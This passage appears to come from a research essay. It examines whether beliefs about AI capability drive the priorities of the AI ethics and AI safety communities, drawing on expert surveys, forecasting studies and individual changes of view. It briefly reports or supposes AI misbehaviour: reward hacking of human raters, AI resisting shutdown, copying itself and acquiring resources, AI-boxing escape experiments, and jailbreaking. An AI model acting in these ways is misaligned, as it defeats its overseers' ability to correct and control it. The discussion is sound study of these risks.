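Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if its result can be checked easily and reliably, as with a sum or a program that has to pass a test. Deciding which experiment is worth running is open-ended, because experts may disagree and the answer may not be clear for years.

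Reinforcement learning gives good reason to expect such a gap. An automatic check can score millions of attempts cheaply. Human experts are slow and expensive, and a model can learn to get high scores from them without doing good work.

The group's CRUX project tests agents on long, messy tasks. In its first results on research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers that frontier agents produced. Leading conferences also reject most papers by people, but an unambiguous rejection suggests that the agents' papers were not close to acceptance. METR's staff were also disappointed when they asked models to design new evaluations.

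It is less clear whether the gap is growing. From late 2025 to the autumn of 2026, the best score rose from 40 to 94 percent on FrontierMath, where a program can check the answers, and from 2.5 to 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work. The difference between the two scores grew from about 38 points to about 53, which a critic could call a widening gap. But the ratio of the first score to the second fell from 16 to 2.3, which an optimist could call rapid catching up. The two tests are also not on the same scale, and a freelance project with a written brief is less open-ended than research.

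Some people fear that AI will soon improve itself without human help. If AI research is mostly open-ended, high scores in mathematics and programming are a poor guide to when that could happen. But parts of AI research are quite easy to verify. A researcher who changes a training method can measure whether the model's loss falls, so AI could speed up that kind of work considerably without good judgement about everything else.

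The group also checks companies' claims about their agents. After Google said that its agents had built an operating system for $916, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues used the case to argue for independent evaluation (*Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, 2026). Checking hyped claims is more productive than dismissing them, because some may turn out to be true.

### Whether the two literatures are converging

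Individual essays cannot show how a whole field has responded. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh provide broader evidence from their collection of 3,550 papers. A language-processing program called SentenceBERT turned each paper's title and abstract into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The researchers compared two embeddings, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

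cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

This treats each list as an arrow and measures the angle θ between the arrows. The result is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

For each year, they averaged the similarity between every ethics paper and every safety paper, and found that the average had risen over time. They then compared each year's safety papers with the average embedding of the whole ethics collection, and did the reverse for the ethics papers. They found that the safety papers had mainly moved toward ethics, rather than the other way around.

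This is roughly the opposite of what one would expect if better AI had converted ethics scholars to the concerns of AI safety. A likely reason is that safety researchers used to write about hypothetical systems or simple simulated ones, and now have products with hundreds of millions of users to study. Ethics papers have changed too, with more of them since 2024 dealing with malicious uses such as deepfakes and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions).

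The fields still approach agents differently. Ethics researchers usually study what happens when people interact with agents, while safety researchers concentrate on agents that act alone or with other agents. Ethics studies often involve the people a system affects, which safety studies almost never do. The ethics papers did not, however, study the monitoring of models' written reasoning, an important safety method.

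The measured convergence could have more mundane causes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that researchers may increasingly use AI to write, which would make all abstracts sound more alike. Both fields also now study language models, so their papers share a vocabulary even when they address different problems. The choice of papers matters too, because the safety collection is partly hand-picked and leaves out blog posts. The collection ends on July 9, 2025, before the results in hacking and mathematics that Gebru and Bender were responding to.

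Two abstracts can also cover the same subject and disagree. One might use the dangers of jailbreaking to argue that companies should keep their models secret, and another might use them to argue that outsiders need more access. SentenceBERT would probably give the two very similar embeddings.

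## Who changed position as the systems improved

Trends in a field's papers don't show whether anyone changed their mind, since newcomers alone can shift a field. Individual cases are more informative. A person may revise a capability belief, such as when AI will outperform people, or a priority, meaning which harms they work on or warn about first. If capability beliefs help produce priorities, people who greatly revise their capability beliefs should often revise their priorities too, though not always. In the invented example near the start, raising the chance of powerful AI from 10 to 90 percent left the ranking of risks unchanged.

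### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, changed both their beliefs and their priorities. Hinton left Google in May 2023, partly because of his age. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he also left because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with ours. He told The New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away". Analytics India Magazine gives his revised estimate as 5 to 20 years. In a lecture at Oxford in February 2024, he gave a 50 percent chance that AI would be smarter than us within 20 years.

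Hinton's reasoning was mostly about how machines learn. He estimated that GPT-4 had about a trillion connections and the brain about 100 trillion, yet GPT-4 knew far more facts than any person. He thought its learning algorithm might therefore be better than the brain's. Copies of a model can also learn from different data and then combine the changes to their weights, while people have to explain things to each other in sentences. This point about copies is much stronger than the comparison of facts, which is weak evidence because GPT-4 had read vastly more text than anyone could in a lifetime.

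After Hinton's beliefs changed, CNN asked him about Timnit Gebru, who had lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over the stochastic parrots paper. He said that her concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as machines taking over.

*Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, 2023) gives the most detailed account of such a change. For most of his career, Bengio had not thought about harmful uses of his research because the results "seemed so far from human capabilities". By 2023 he believed he had been "wrong and short-sighted". He had expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, but he now gave a 90 percent chance that it would arrive in 5 to 20 years. TIME reports that he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. He told WNYC Studios that the unexpected rise in the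 abilities of ChatGPT and GPT-4 prompted the letter asking for a pause, which he had signed.

Bengio's account fits the hypothesis closely. The danger had not seemed relevant to him while his estimate of what AI could do was low, and his priorities changed when he raised it. But LeCun knew the technology as well as Bengio did, saw the same systems, and told the BBC in June 2023 that fears of an AI takeover were "preposterously ridiculous". So the new models alone were not enough to change an expert's mind. Bengio asks why rational colleagues who share humanist values disagree so strongly, and thinks psychology is part of the answer.

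Hinton and Bengio had spent their careers making neural networks work, and neither had belonged to the AI ethics or AI safety community. Their changes of position show that new capabilities can turn a builder of AI into a critic, but they don't show that an ethics researcher would move to safety research for the same reason.

### Hofstadter's partial change

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, changed some of his views. In June 2022 he wrote in The Economist that GPT-3, when asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, had answered October 2016. He called the answer "cluelessly clueless". A year later, in an interview quoted in *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*, he said that progress had been "so unexpected that it has caught me off guard". He thought it conceivable that AI would destroy humanity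 or make it almost insignificant.

The next month, Hofstadter was still warning against trusting language models, even though he had raised his estimate of what AI might become. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes him saying that it is "a deep mistake" to treat systems with no experience of the world outside text as reliable authorities about it. Bender could agree with him on that point.

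The change was also less sudden than it looked. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* points out that Hofstadter had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014. Melanie Mitchell, his former student, recounts in a 2019 book that he told a group of Google engineers he was terrified that simple methods might reproduce music and other things he valued most in human minds. So his fear came before the systems that seemed to justify it, and it depended as much on what he valued as on what machines could do.

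### Sceptics who gave less ground

François Chollet designed ARC-AGI, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few examples of an unfamiliar rule, which the solver has to work out and apply, so memorized facts help little. In June 2024 Chollet said on a podcast that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because language models had drawn attention away from other approaches. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 76 percent on the benchmark, or 88 percent with far more computation, compared with about 5 percent for GPT-4o. Chollet called this "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities".

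He added that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles and was not AGI. The next month, he announced a company to pursue program synthesis, in which a system searches for a short program that solves the problem. He had favoured this kind of approach before o3, so his research priorities had not changed, although his belief about performance had.

Gary Marcus has conceded less. He published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in 2022, and in August 2025 he called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". When models did better by writing and running code, he counted that as support for his long-standing view that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols. He has a point, since a model that uses a calculator or a proof checker is a hybrid. But pre-training loss kept falling in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that deep learning was hitting a wall.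 He still supports regulation because his support never depended on AI being very capable, as his reasons for signing the 2023 letter showed.

Melanie Mitchell had less to retract. Her 2023 review with Krakauer allowed that models might develop a kind of understanding unlike ours, which would fit both brilliant results and strange failures. In 2024 she and Martha Lewis tested GPT models of the time on letter puzzles of a kind Hofstadter had invented, such as "If ABC becomes ABD, what does IJK become?" When they shuffled the alphabet, people did nearly as well as before, but the models did much worse. She had also argued, in a public debate against Bengio in June 2023, that AI was not an existential threat.

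Some ethics researchers accepted that AI systems had become more capable and saw this as more reason to pursue their existing concerns. Margaret Mitchell came to treat agents as a serious danger, but she still worried about privacy and human control. Samuel Bowman, who wrote about underclaiming and came from language research rather than AI ethics, changed his position more. In 2021 he found the arguments about catastrophic risk inconclusive, and the next year he went to Anthropic, where he has worked on alignment.

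### What language researchers believed before ChatGPT

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often people change their minds, because scientists get interviewed for announcing a change of mind but not for keeping the same view. Surveys reduce this problem. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) surveyed language researchers in May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT. Its analysis covers the 327 of 480 respondents who had recently co-authored at least two papers in the field. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements, then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree.

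Respondents greatly overestimated their colleagues' faith in scale. On average, they guessed that 47 percent would agree that existing techniques, scaled up with the resources available this century, could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17 percent did. Many critics of scaling evidently thought the view they opposed was much more popular than it was. Respondents were more accurate about whether a text-only model could understand language, guessing on average that 49 percent would say it could, when 51 percent did. For models that also learn from images or other data, 67 percent said they could.

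Among respondents who thought AGI should be a significant priority for the field, 74 percent said that recent work was a significant step towards it, compared with 37 percent of the others. This correlation is what the hypothesis predicts, but it doesn't show which belief came first.

The answers about catastrophe fit this pattern less well. Thirty-six percent of respondents agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Agreement was higher among women (46 percent) and members of underrepresented minorities (53 percent). Yet women were much less likely than men to think that a text-only model could understand language (37 percent against 58 percent). Michael and colleagues suggest that people from groups AI has already harmed may be more pessimistic about managing it in future. If so, concern about present injustice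 can increase concern about catastrophe, even in people who are sceptical about what models understand. The question also allowed for a catastrophe caused by failure, such as a military trusting a bad system.

The sample was skewed towards Americans and Twitter users, and covered only about 5 percent of eligible researchers. It still shows that the field was divided about AGI before ChatGPT, and that many of its members were worried about catastrophe.

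### Earlier dates, much the same fears

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has repeatedly asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares the answers of 738 researchers in summer 2022 with those of 2,778 in October 2023. The extinction figures in the table come from the preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024).

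| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of machines better at every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance that all jobs could be automated | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 5% |
| Mean answer to the same question | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Median chance of that outcome through loss of control | 10% | 10% |

The first date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in little more than a year, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Predictions for narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, changed far less. The dates for 32 such tasks moved one year earlier on average, though 11 moved later.

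The wording of a question affects the forecasts even more than a year of rapid progress. Half of the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance, and the others gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. In 2023 the first method gave a 50 percent chance within 17 years, and the second gave it within 34 years. This doesn't explain the change since 2022, because both surveys combined the two methods, but it is a reason not to take 2047 literally. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, the date also depends on how analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves.

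The unchanged fear of extinction is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the question set no deadline. Someone who thinks AI has a 5 percent chance of destroying humanity whenever it arrives has no reason to raise that number when the expected arrival moves from 2060 to 2047. A better test is whether researchers wanted to do more about the danger now. In 2023, 70 percent said that society should give AI safety research a higher priority, only slightly more than in 2022. Most called the alignment problem important and hard, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

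The survey also suggests that researchers didn't see safety and ethics as competitors. Respondents gave safety research almost the same priority whether or not the definition they read mentioned work on reducing bias. When Grace and colleagues asked which future scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern, 86 percent chose false information, 73 percent chose authoritarian control of populations and 71 percent chose worsening inequality.

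Only 15 percent of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part, so people worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. Grace argues in *FAQ* that this can't explain the extinction figure. The invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of superhuman machines also gave a median of 5 percent. This is good evidence against the charge that committed safety researchers produced the result, but it doesn't show whether people with no previous interest can give meaningful probabilities.

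### Asking the same people again

The 2022 and 2023 surveys reached mostly different people, so they cannot show how many individuals changed their minds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a survey from late 2019 that went back to some of the 2016 respondents. Their combined forecast for human-level AI had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. The result gives no sign that advances between 2016 and 2019 had shortened their timelines.

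More recent evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, the institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters how much AI would affect society by 2040. Participants answered on a ten-level scale on which level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The averages rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. When members of the public are included, about three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

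The experts gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. Together, these answers imply only about a 40 percent chance by 2050. To count as AGI, a system has to outperform nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every professional occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The experts expected AI to matter as much as electricity, and 57.5 percent expected its effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive.

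However, AI researchers may be growing more cautious. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 35 percent of AI researchers would feel most optimistic about humanity's future if AI progress were slower, and 38 percent if it were faster. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions and samples differ, so the increase is uncertain. If it is real, priorities have started to change, three years after the large revision in dates.

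### What safety researchers failed to foresee

The new systems also contradicted safety researchers' expectations. In the early 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about "seed AI", a program that would become powerful by repeatedly rewriting its own code. Companies instead produced capable AI by training ever larger networks on human writing, spending enormous sums and selling products at every stage. Yudkowsky said in a March 2023 interview that GPT-4 was smarter than he had expected this technology to become. Like many sceptics, he had underestimated language models, but he took this as a reason for more alarm.

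Older thought experiments also gave a misleading picture of how people would instruct a powerful AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined a machine that is given the goal of making people smile and paralyses their faces into permanent grins. He argued that such a machine might understand what we meant and still pursue the literal goal. But the example assumes that developers would have to specify a goal precisely before the machine grasped ordinary human concepts. Language models learn those concepts in pre-training, and usually interpret a request such as "cheer me up" sensibly. That should somewhat reduce the fear of absurdly literal machines, but it does much less to reduce the fear of reward hacking, since a model can understand a task and still learn to cheat at it.

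Safety writers also put a lot of effort into working out whether people could keep a superhuman AI in a "box", cut off from the world. In 2002, Yudkowsky ran experiments in which he played the AI and tried to persuade a volunteer over text chat to let him out. Developers turned out to be less cautious than these writers had assumed. OpenAI began connecting ChatGPT to the web in March 2023, within four months of its release, because customers would find it useful.

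Some safety researchers changed their methods in response to faster progress. In January 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It still ranked the risks the same way but had changed its view of which work could still help.

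### Timelines after GPT-5

GPT-5 disappointed many people when it appeared in August 2025, and some safety researchers lengthened their timelines. Ryan Greenblatt lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would automate AI research within the next few years, because progress had been steady but without the large jump he had thought possible. The *AI 2027* team also pushed its dates back that December. These revisions made the researchers' work seem less urgent, which counts against the suspicion that they treat every result as bad news.

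The revisions were too small to change anyone's ranking of risks. A researcher who moves the arrival of dangerous AI from 2028 to 2031 has more time to prepare but still has reason to do so. People with longer timelines also didn't clearly make better short-term forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the same forecasters, who had fairly short timelines overall, were about right on benchmarks as a group but overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

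As progress picked up in 2026, some safety researchers moved the other way. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human preferences, had long argued that AI would transform the world gradually enough to give people some warning. In September, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He had already made preventing such an outcome his life's work, so even a large change in his timeline could hardly change his priorities.

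## Whether beliefs about capability drive priorities or justify them

Hinton and Bengio both said that their beliefs about AI changed before their main worries did. Such accounts are useful evidence, but people are often poor judges of why they believe things. Someone who wants to keep working on a problem may settle on whatever estimate of AI's abilities makes that problem look important.

### Three explanations and what they predict

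One explanation for the link between people's beliefs about AI capability and their priorities is that the beliefs drive the priorities. For example, someone concludes that machines will soon surpass people and therefore decides that keeping control of the machines is urgent.

Alternatively, the priorities may drive the beliefs through motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept evidence easily when it supports a welcome conclusion and to look hard for flaws when it doesn't. A researcher who has spent ten years on discrimination in hiring has some reason to hope that AI takeover is a fantasy, because concern about it could draw money and attention away from her subject. Someone who has spent as long studying takeover has a similar motive to think that powerful AI is close.

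Training, politics or peers might also shape both people's beliefs about capability and their priorities. A student might learn from the same teachers to doubt that machines understand language and to study how technology harms minorities, without inferring either from the other.

| Explanation | What should happen as AI improves |
|---|---|
| Beliefs drive priorities | People who greatly raise their estimate of AI's abilities often move catastrophe up their ranking of risks |
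| Priorities drive beliefs | People keep their ranking and find fault with results that threaten it |
| A common cause drives both | New results change the ranking very little, but people who move to a different community change both |

All three explanations predict that beliefs and priorities will be correlated at any one time, so a single survey isn't enough to distinguish them. They may also all be partly true. A person whose ranking of priorities stays the same while AI improves is not necessarily biased, as the earlier invented example showed.

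### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and worriers

The most thorough attempt to find out why people disagree about AI risk was an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to identify what would settle their dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project in full, and a journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

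The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had all put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1 percent in the institute's 2022 tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Many came through recommendations from Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and from the effective altruism movement.

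The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarize each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

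| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

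The discussions accounted for little of the small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because the public and policymakers had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap very well. In a survey at the end, each group's list of the other side's best arguments was much like the other side's own list.

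These people do not appear to have been unusually stubborn. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament also failed to move either side much. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) gives a comparison from outside the AI debate, based on 29 scholars from 13 completed adversarial collaborations. About 34 percent said that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24 percent that nobody had, and 41 percent that it was complicated.

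### What the two groups disagreed about

The forecasts for powerful AI are the most important result for the split between AI ethics and AI safety. The institute defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work. The sceptics gave this a slightly higher probability than the concerned group did. If low estimates of AI's abilities explained why the sceptics were so calm, their probability should have been much lower.

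But AI that outperforms people at most office work might still be unable to seize power from them. Some sceptics thought that it would also need strong physical abilities, or that a long tail of tasks would still require humans. Although the two groups agreed about an earlier milestone that people often argue about, their dates for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world were 405 years apart. At least part of that gap is probably a disagreement about capability.

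Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the groups' different expectations about how long it would take AI to far surpass humans in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The time needed to reach vastly superhuman AI is clearly a matter of capability, and the difficulty of killing everyone partly is. The other two concern the goals of AI systems and the competence of institutions.

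More general habits of thought also mattered. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been disastrous for others, as when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died out. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Such habits could be a common cause of a person's timelines and fears.

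People who thought a risk was very unlikely didn't always give it a low priority. One sceptic said that a 1 percent risk was a high risk. Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity than to a 25 percent chance. If people whose estimates differ by a factor of 25 can recommend the same policy, agreeing more about capability might not change their recommendations much.

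### How to score a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of a larger dispute. The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, mostly about events before 2030, and turned 33 of them into quick forecasting questions. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened. The institute then calculated their implied estimate of the risk if the event didn't happen.

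*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) explains that a crux's "value of information" depends on how much a forecaster expects each answer to change her mind, weighted by how likely that answer is. A shocking event therefore scores low if it will almost certainly never happen.

The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent and the chance of some other event at 20 percent. If the event happened, she would lower her estimate of catastrophe to 6.2 percent, and if it didn't, she would raise it to 29.7 percent. These numbers are consistent because they average out to her present belief:

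0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.

Her estimate would move by 18.8 points in the first case and 4.7 in the second, so the average change is

0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7 = 7.5 points.

The institute's own measure weighs changes differently and compares them with what the forecaster would learn from being told for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. On that scale, a question like this is only about 5 to 10 percent as informative as knowing the outcome. At least half the participants in each group had a question this informative for them.

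A question about a dramatic event can score zero. In the project's public data, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a sceptic with the alias Eve gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. She saw a 15 percent chance that, before 2030, at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks would rely on AI and a cyberattack would kill or injure at least 100 people. But she would still have put the chance of catastrophe at 3 percent if this had happened, so the answer could not change her mind.

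A separate score, the "value of discrimination", measures whether the answer to a question would bring two people's estimates closer together. In an invented example, Ann puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and Ben puts it at 1 percent. They consider whether, before 2030, an AI will resist being shut down.

| | Chance that it happens | Risk of catastrophe if it does | Risk if it doesn't |
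|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80% | 24% | 4% |
| Ben | 10% | 5.5% | 0.5% |

Ann and Ben are now 19 points apart. The gap will narrow to 18.5 points if the event happens and to 3.5 if it doesn't. It can narrow in both cases because they disagree about how likely the event is. If they agreed on that, and their forecasts were consistent, the average gap after the outcome was known could not be smaller than the gap today.

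The cruxes in the real project were much weaker than this. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents by about 5 percent, from 22.7 points to about 21.5. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would worry them. The concerned group would worry less if several more years of progress produced no such system.

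Progress in many other AI capabilities and near-term economic effects, which people argue about constantly, were poor cruxes. McCaslin and colleagues found something similar when eight superforecasters rated questions about extinction. On a scale where the oracle scores 100 percent, a question about AI causing large-scale deaths with an ineffective response scored 6.3 percent. A well-known bet on whether a machine will pass the Turing test scored 0.27 percent, and a question about machines matching human intelligence scored 0.14 percent. These low scores suggest that winning an argument about the next milestone would seldom change anyone's mind about extinction. The forecasters may still have thought capability relevant, since someone who already expects a milestone learns little when it arrives.

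The weak cruxes also have more mundane explanations. Events before 2030 can provide only limited evidence about the rest of the century. A consistent forecaster who puts a risk at 0.1 percent can see at most a 10 percent chance of later raising that estimate above 1 percent. And participants may have missed the best questions.

One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. This would be expected if people take their views from their social circle. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants saw their peers as a source of information, because if people whose judgement you trust change their minds, they have probably learned something important. The project could not distinguish between these explanations, and a researcher may not know which one accounts for her own beliefs.

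### AI as a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts. About two-thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5, and their answers formed two clusters.

People with the "controllable tool" view tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that warnings of catastrophe are overstated, and that we can always switch off an AI that misbehaves. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view tended to expect advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation and to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field counted beliefs as linked even when their correlation was as low as 0.25, so the clusters are loose and many people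 presumably hold a mix of both views.

The table shows average agreement with four of the statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

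The safety researchers were more confident that current methods could lead to AGI and more worried about catastrophe, as all three explanations predict. But there were only about ten of them, and most had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that also supported Field's research. Across the whole sample, 42 percent agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, while 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least 19 percent must have agreed with both, so for them a long timeline evidently did not rule out concern about catastrophe.

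The tool cluster is a poor match for AI ethics. Its members tended to want AGI soon or as fast as possible. Many ethics scholars also call AI a tool, but they object to AGI as a goal or want less AI altogether. The cluster is closer to AI accelerationism, the third camp in Häggström's account of the debate, whose members fear that too much caution will delay the benefits of AI. Häggström includes Yann LeCun and the investor Marc Andreessen in this camp. People who believe AI is a tool can therefore want to speed it up or stop it, depending on who they think will control it and whom it will be used on.

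Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from ignorance of safety research. Only 21 percent of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63 percent had at most heard of it. Respondents who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. But the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. Causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

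An experiment within the survey could in principle have shown whether beliefs about capability drive priorities or justify them. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four texts, three of them warnings about powerful technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Respondents became slightly more worried on average, but the change was too small to be sure of and differed little between texts. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

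### Disagreements among podcast guests

*Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, covers many more speakers. It draws on what guests said about AI in nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast between 2018 and March 2026. These were mostly separate interviews, so a "disagreement" here means two statements that can't both be true, even if the speakers never met.

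A group of language models broke each guest's argument into premises and labelled each one as a present fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about the same risk to find premises that contradicted each other. They also tried to separate the root disagreements from those that would disappear if the guests settled something else.

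On existential risk, about 40 percent of the root disagreements were about causes, 26 percent about forecasts, 19 percent about present facts and 11 percent about values. Present facts made up 39 percent of all the premises, so the guests contradicted each other about them only half as often as that share would suggest. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, disagreed about how gradually AI would develop and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

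This supports the view that different expectations about AI separate optimists from pessimists more than different values do. Some values may still have been missed, because speakers often leave them unstated. The models tried to fill in unstated premises, which made up 42.5 percent of the value judgements they identified. Two human reviewers had no objection to 196 of the 200 arguments they checked. That gives some reassurance about the extraction but less about motives, since a person whose fears or hopes had shaped their forecast would still present it as a forecast. The study makes no claim about why its speakers held their views.

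The comparison also has a limitation that matters more for AI ethics. The two communities are divided over which risk deserves more attention, and the study could not detect that disagreement because it compared opposing views of the same risk. Two people can agree that extinction would be terrible and still disagree about whether preventing it should come before fighting discrimination.

### The charge that AI ethics researchers don't want to believe

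Häggström accuses many ethics researchers of motivated or careless thinking. He says that those who dismiss existential risk seldom explain what is wrong with the arguments for it, and that the explanations they do give tend to fail under scrutiny. His example is his own debate with the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum in October 2023. He concludes that the reasons may be psychological, and suggests some in what he calls the most speculative part of his essay.

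Häggström suggests several reasons why people dismiss AI safety. One is that speakers got into the habit of joking about the *Terminator* films to seem sensible, and repeated the joke until they believed AI safety was silly. Another is political, since he thinks many ethics researchers see social problems as conflicts between privileged and marginalized groups. A danger that would kill everyone equally doesn't fit that view, so they may accept even weak evidence against it. He also blames his own side's longtermist arguments, which may have made the danger seem less urgent.

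He has very little evidence for any of this. He supports the first idea with general psychology about how people come to believe what they say, but cites no study of ethics researchers. The 2022 survey of language researchers gives some reason to doubt the political explanation, since members of underrepresented minorities were more likely than others to think that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe. This evidence is only indirect, because belonging to a minority is not the same as holding a particular ideology. His starting point is also weak. People may argue badly about existential risk because they have never studied it, and there are better objections, including doubts about whether capable machines would have hostile goals.

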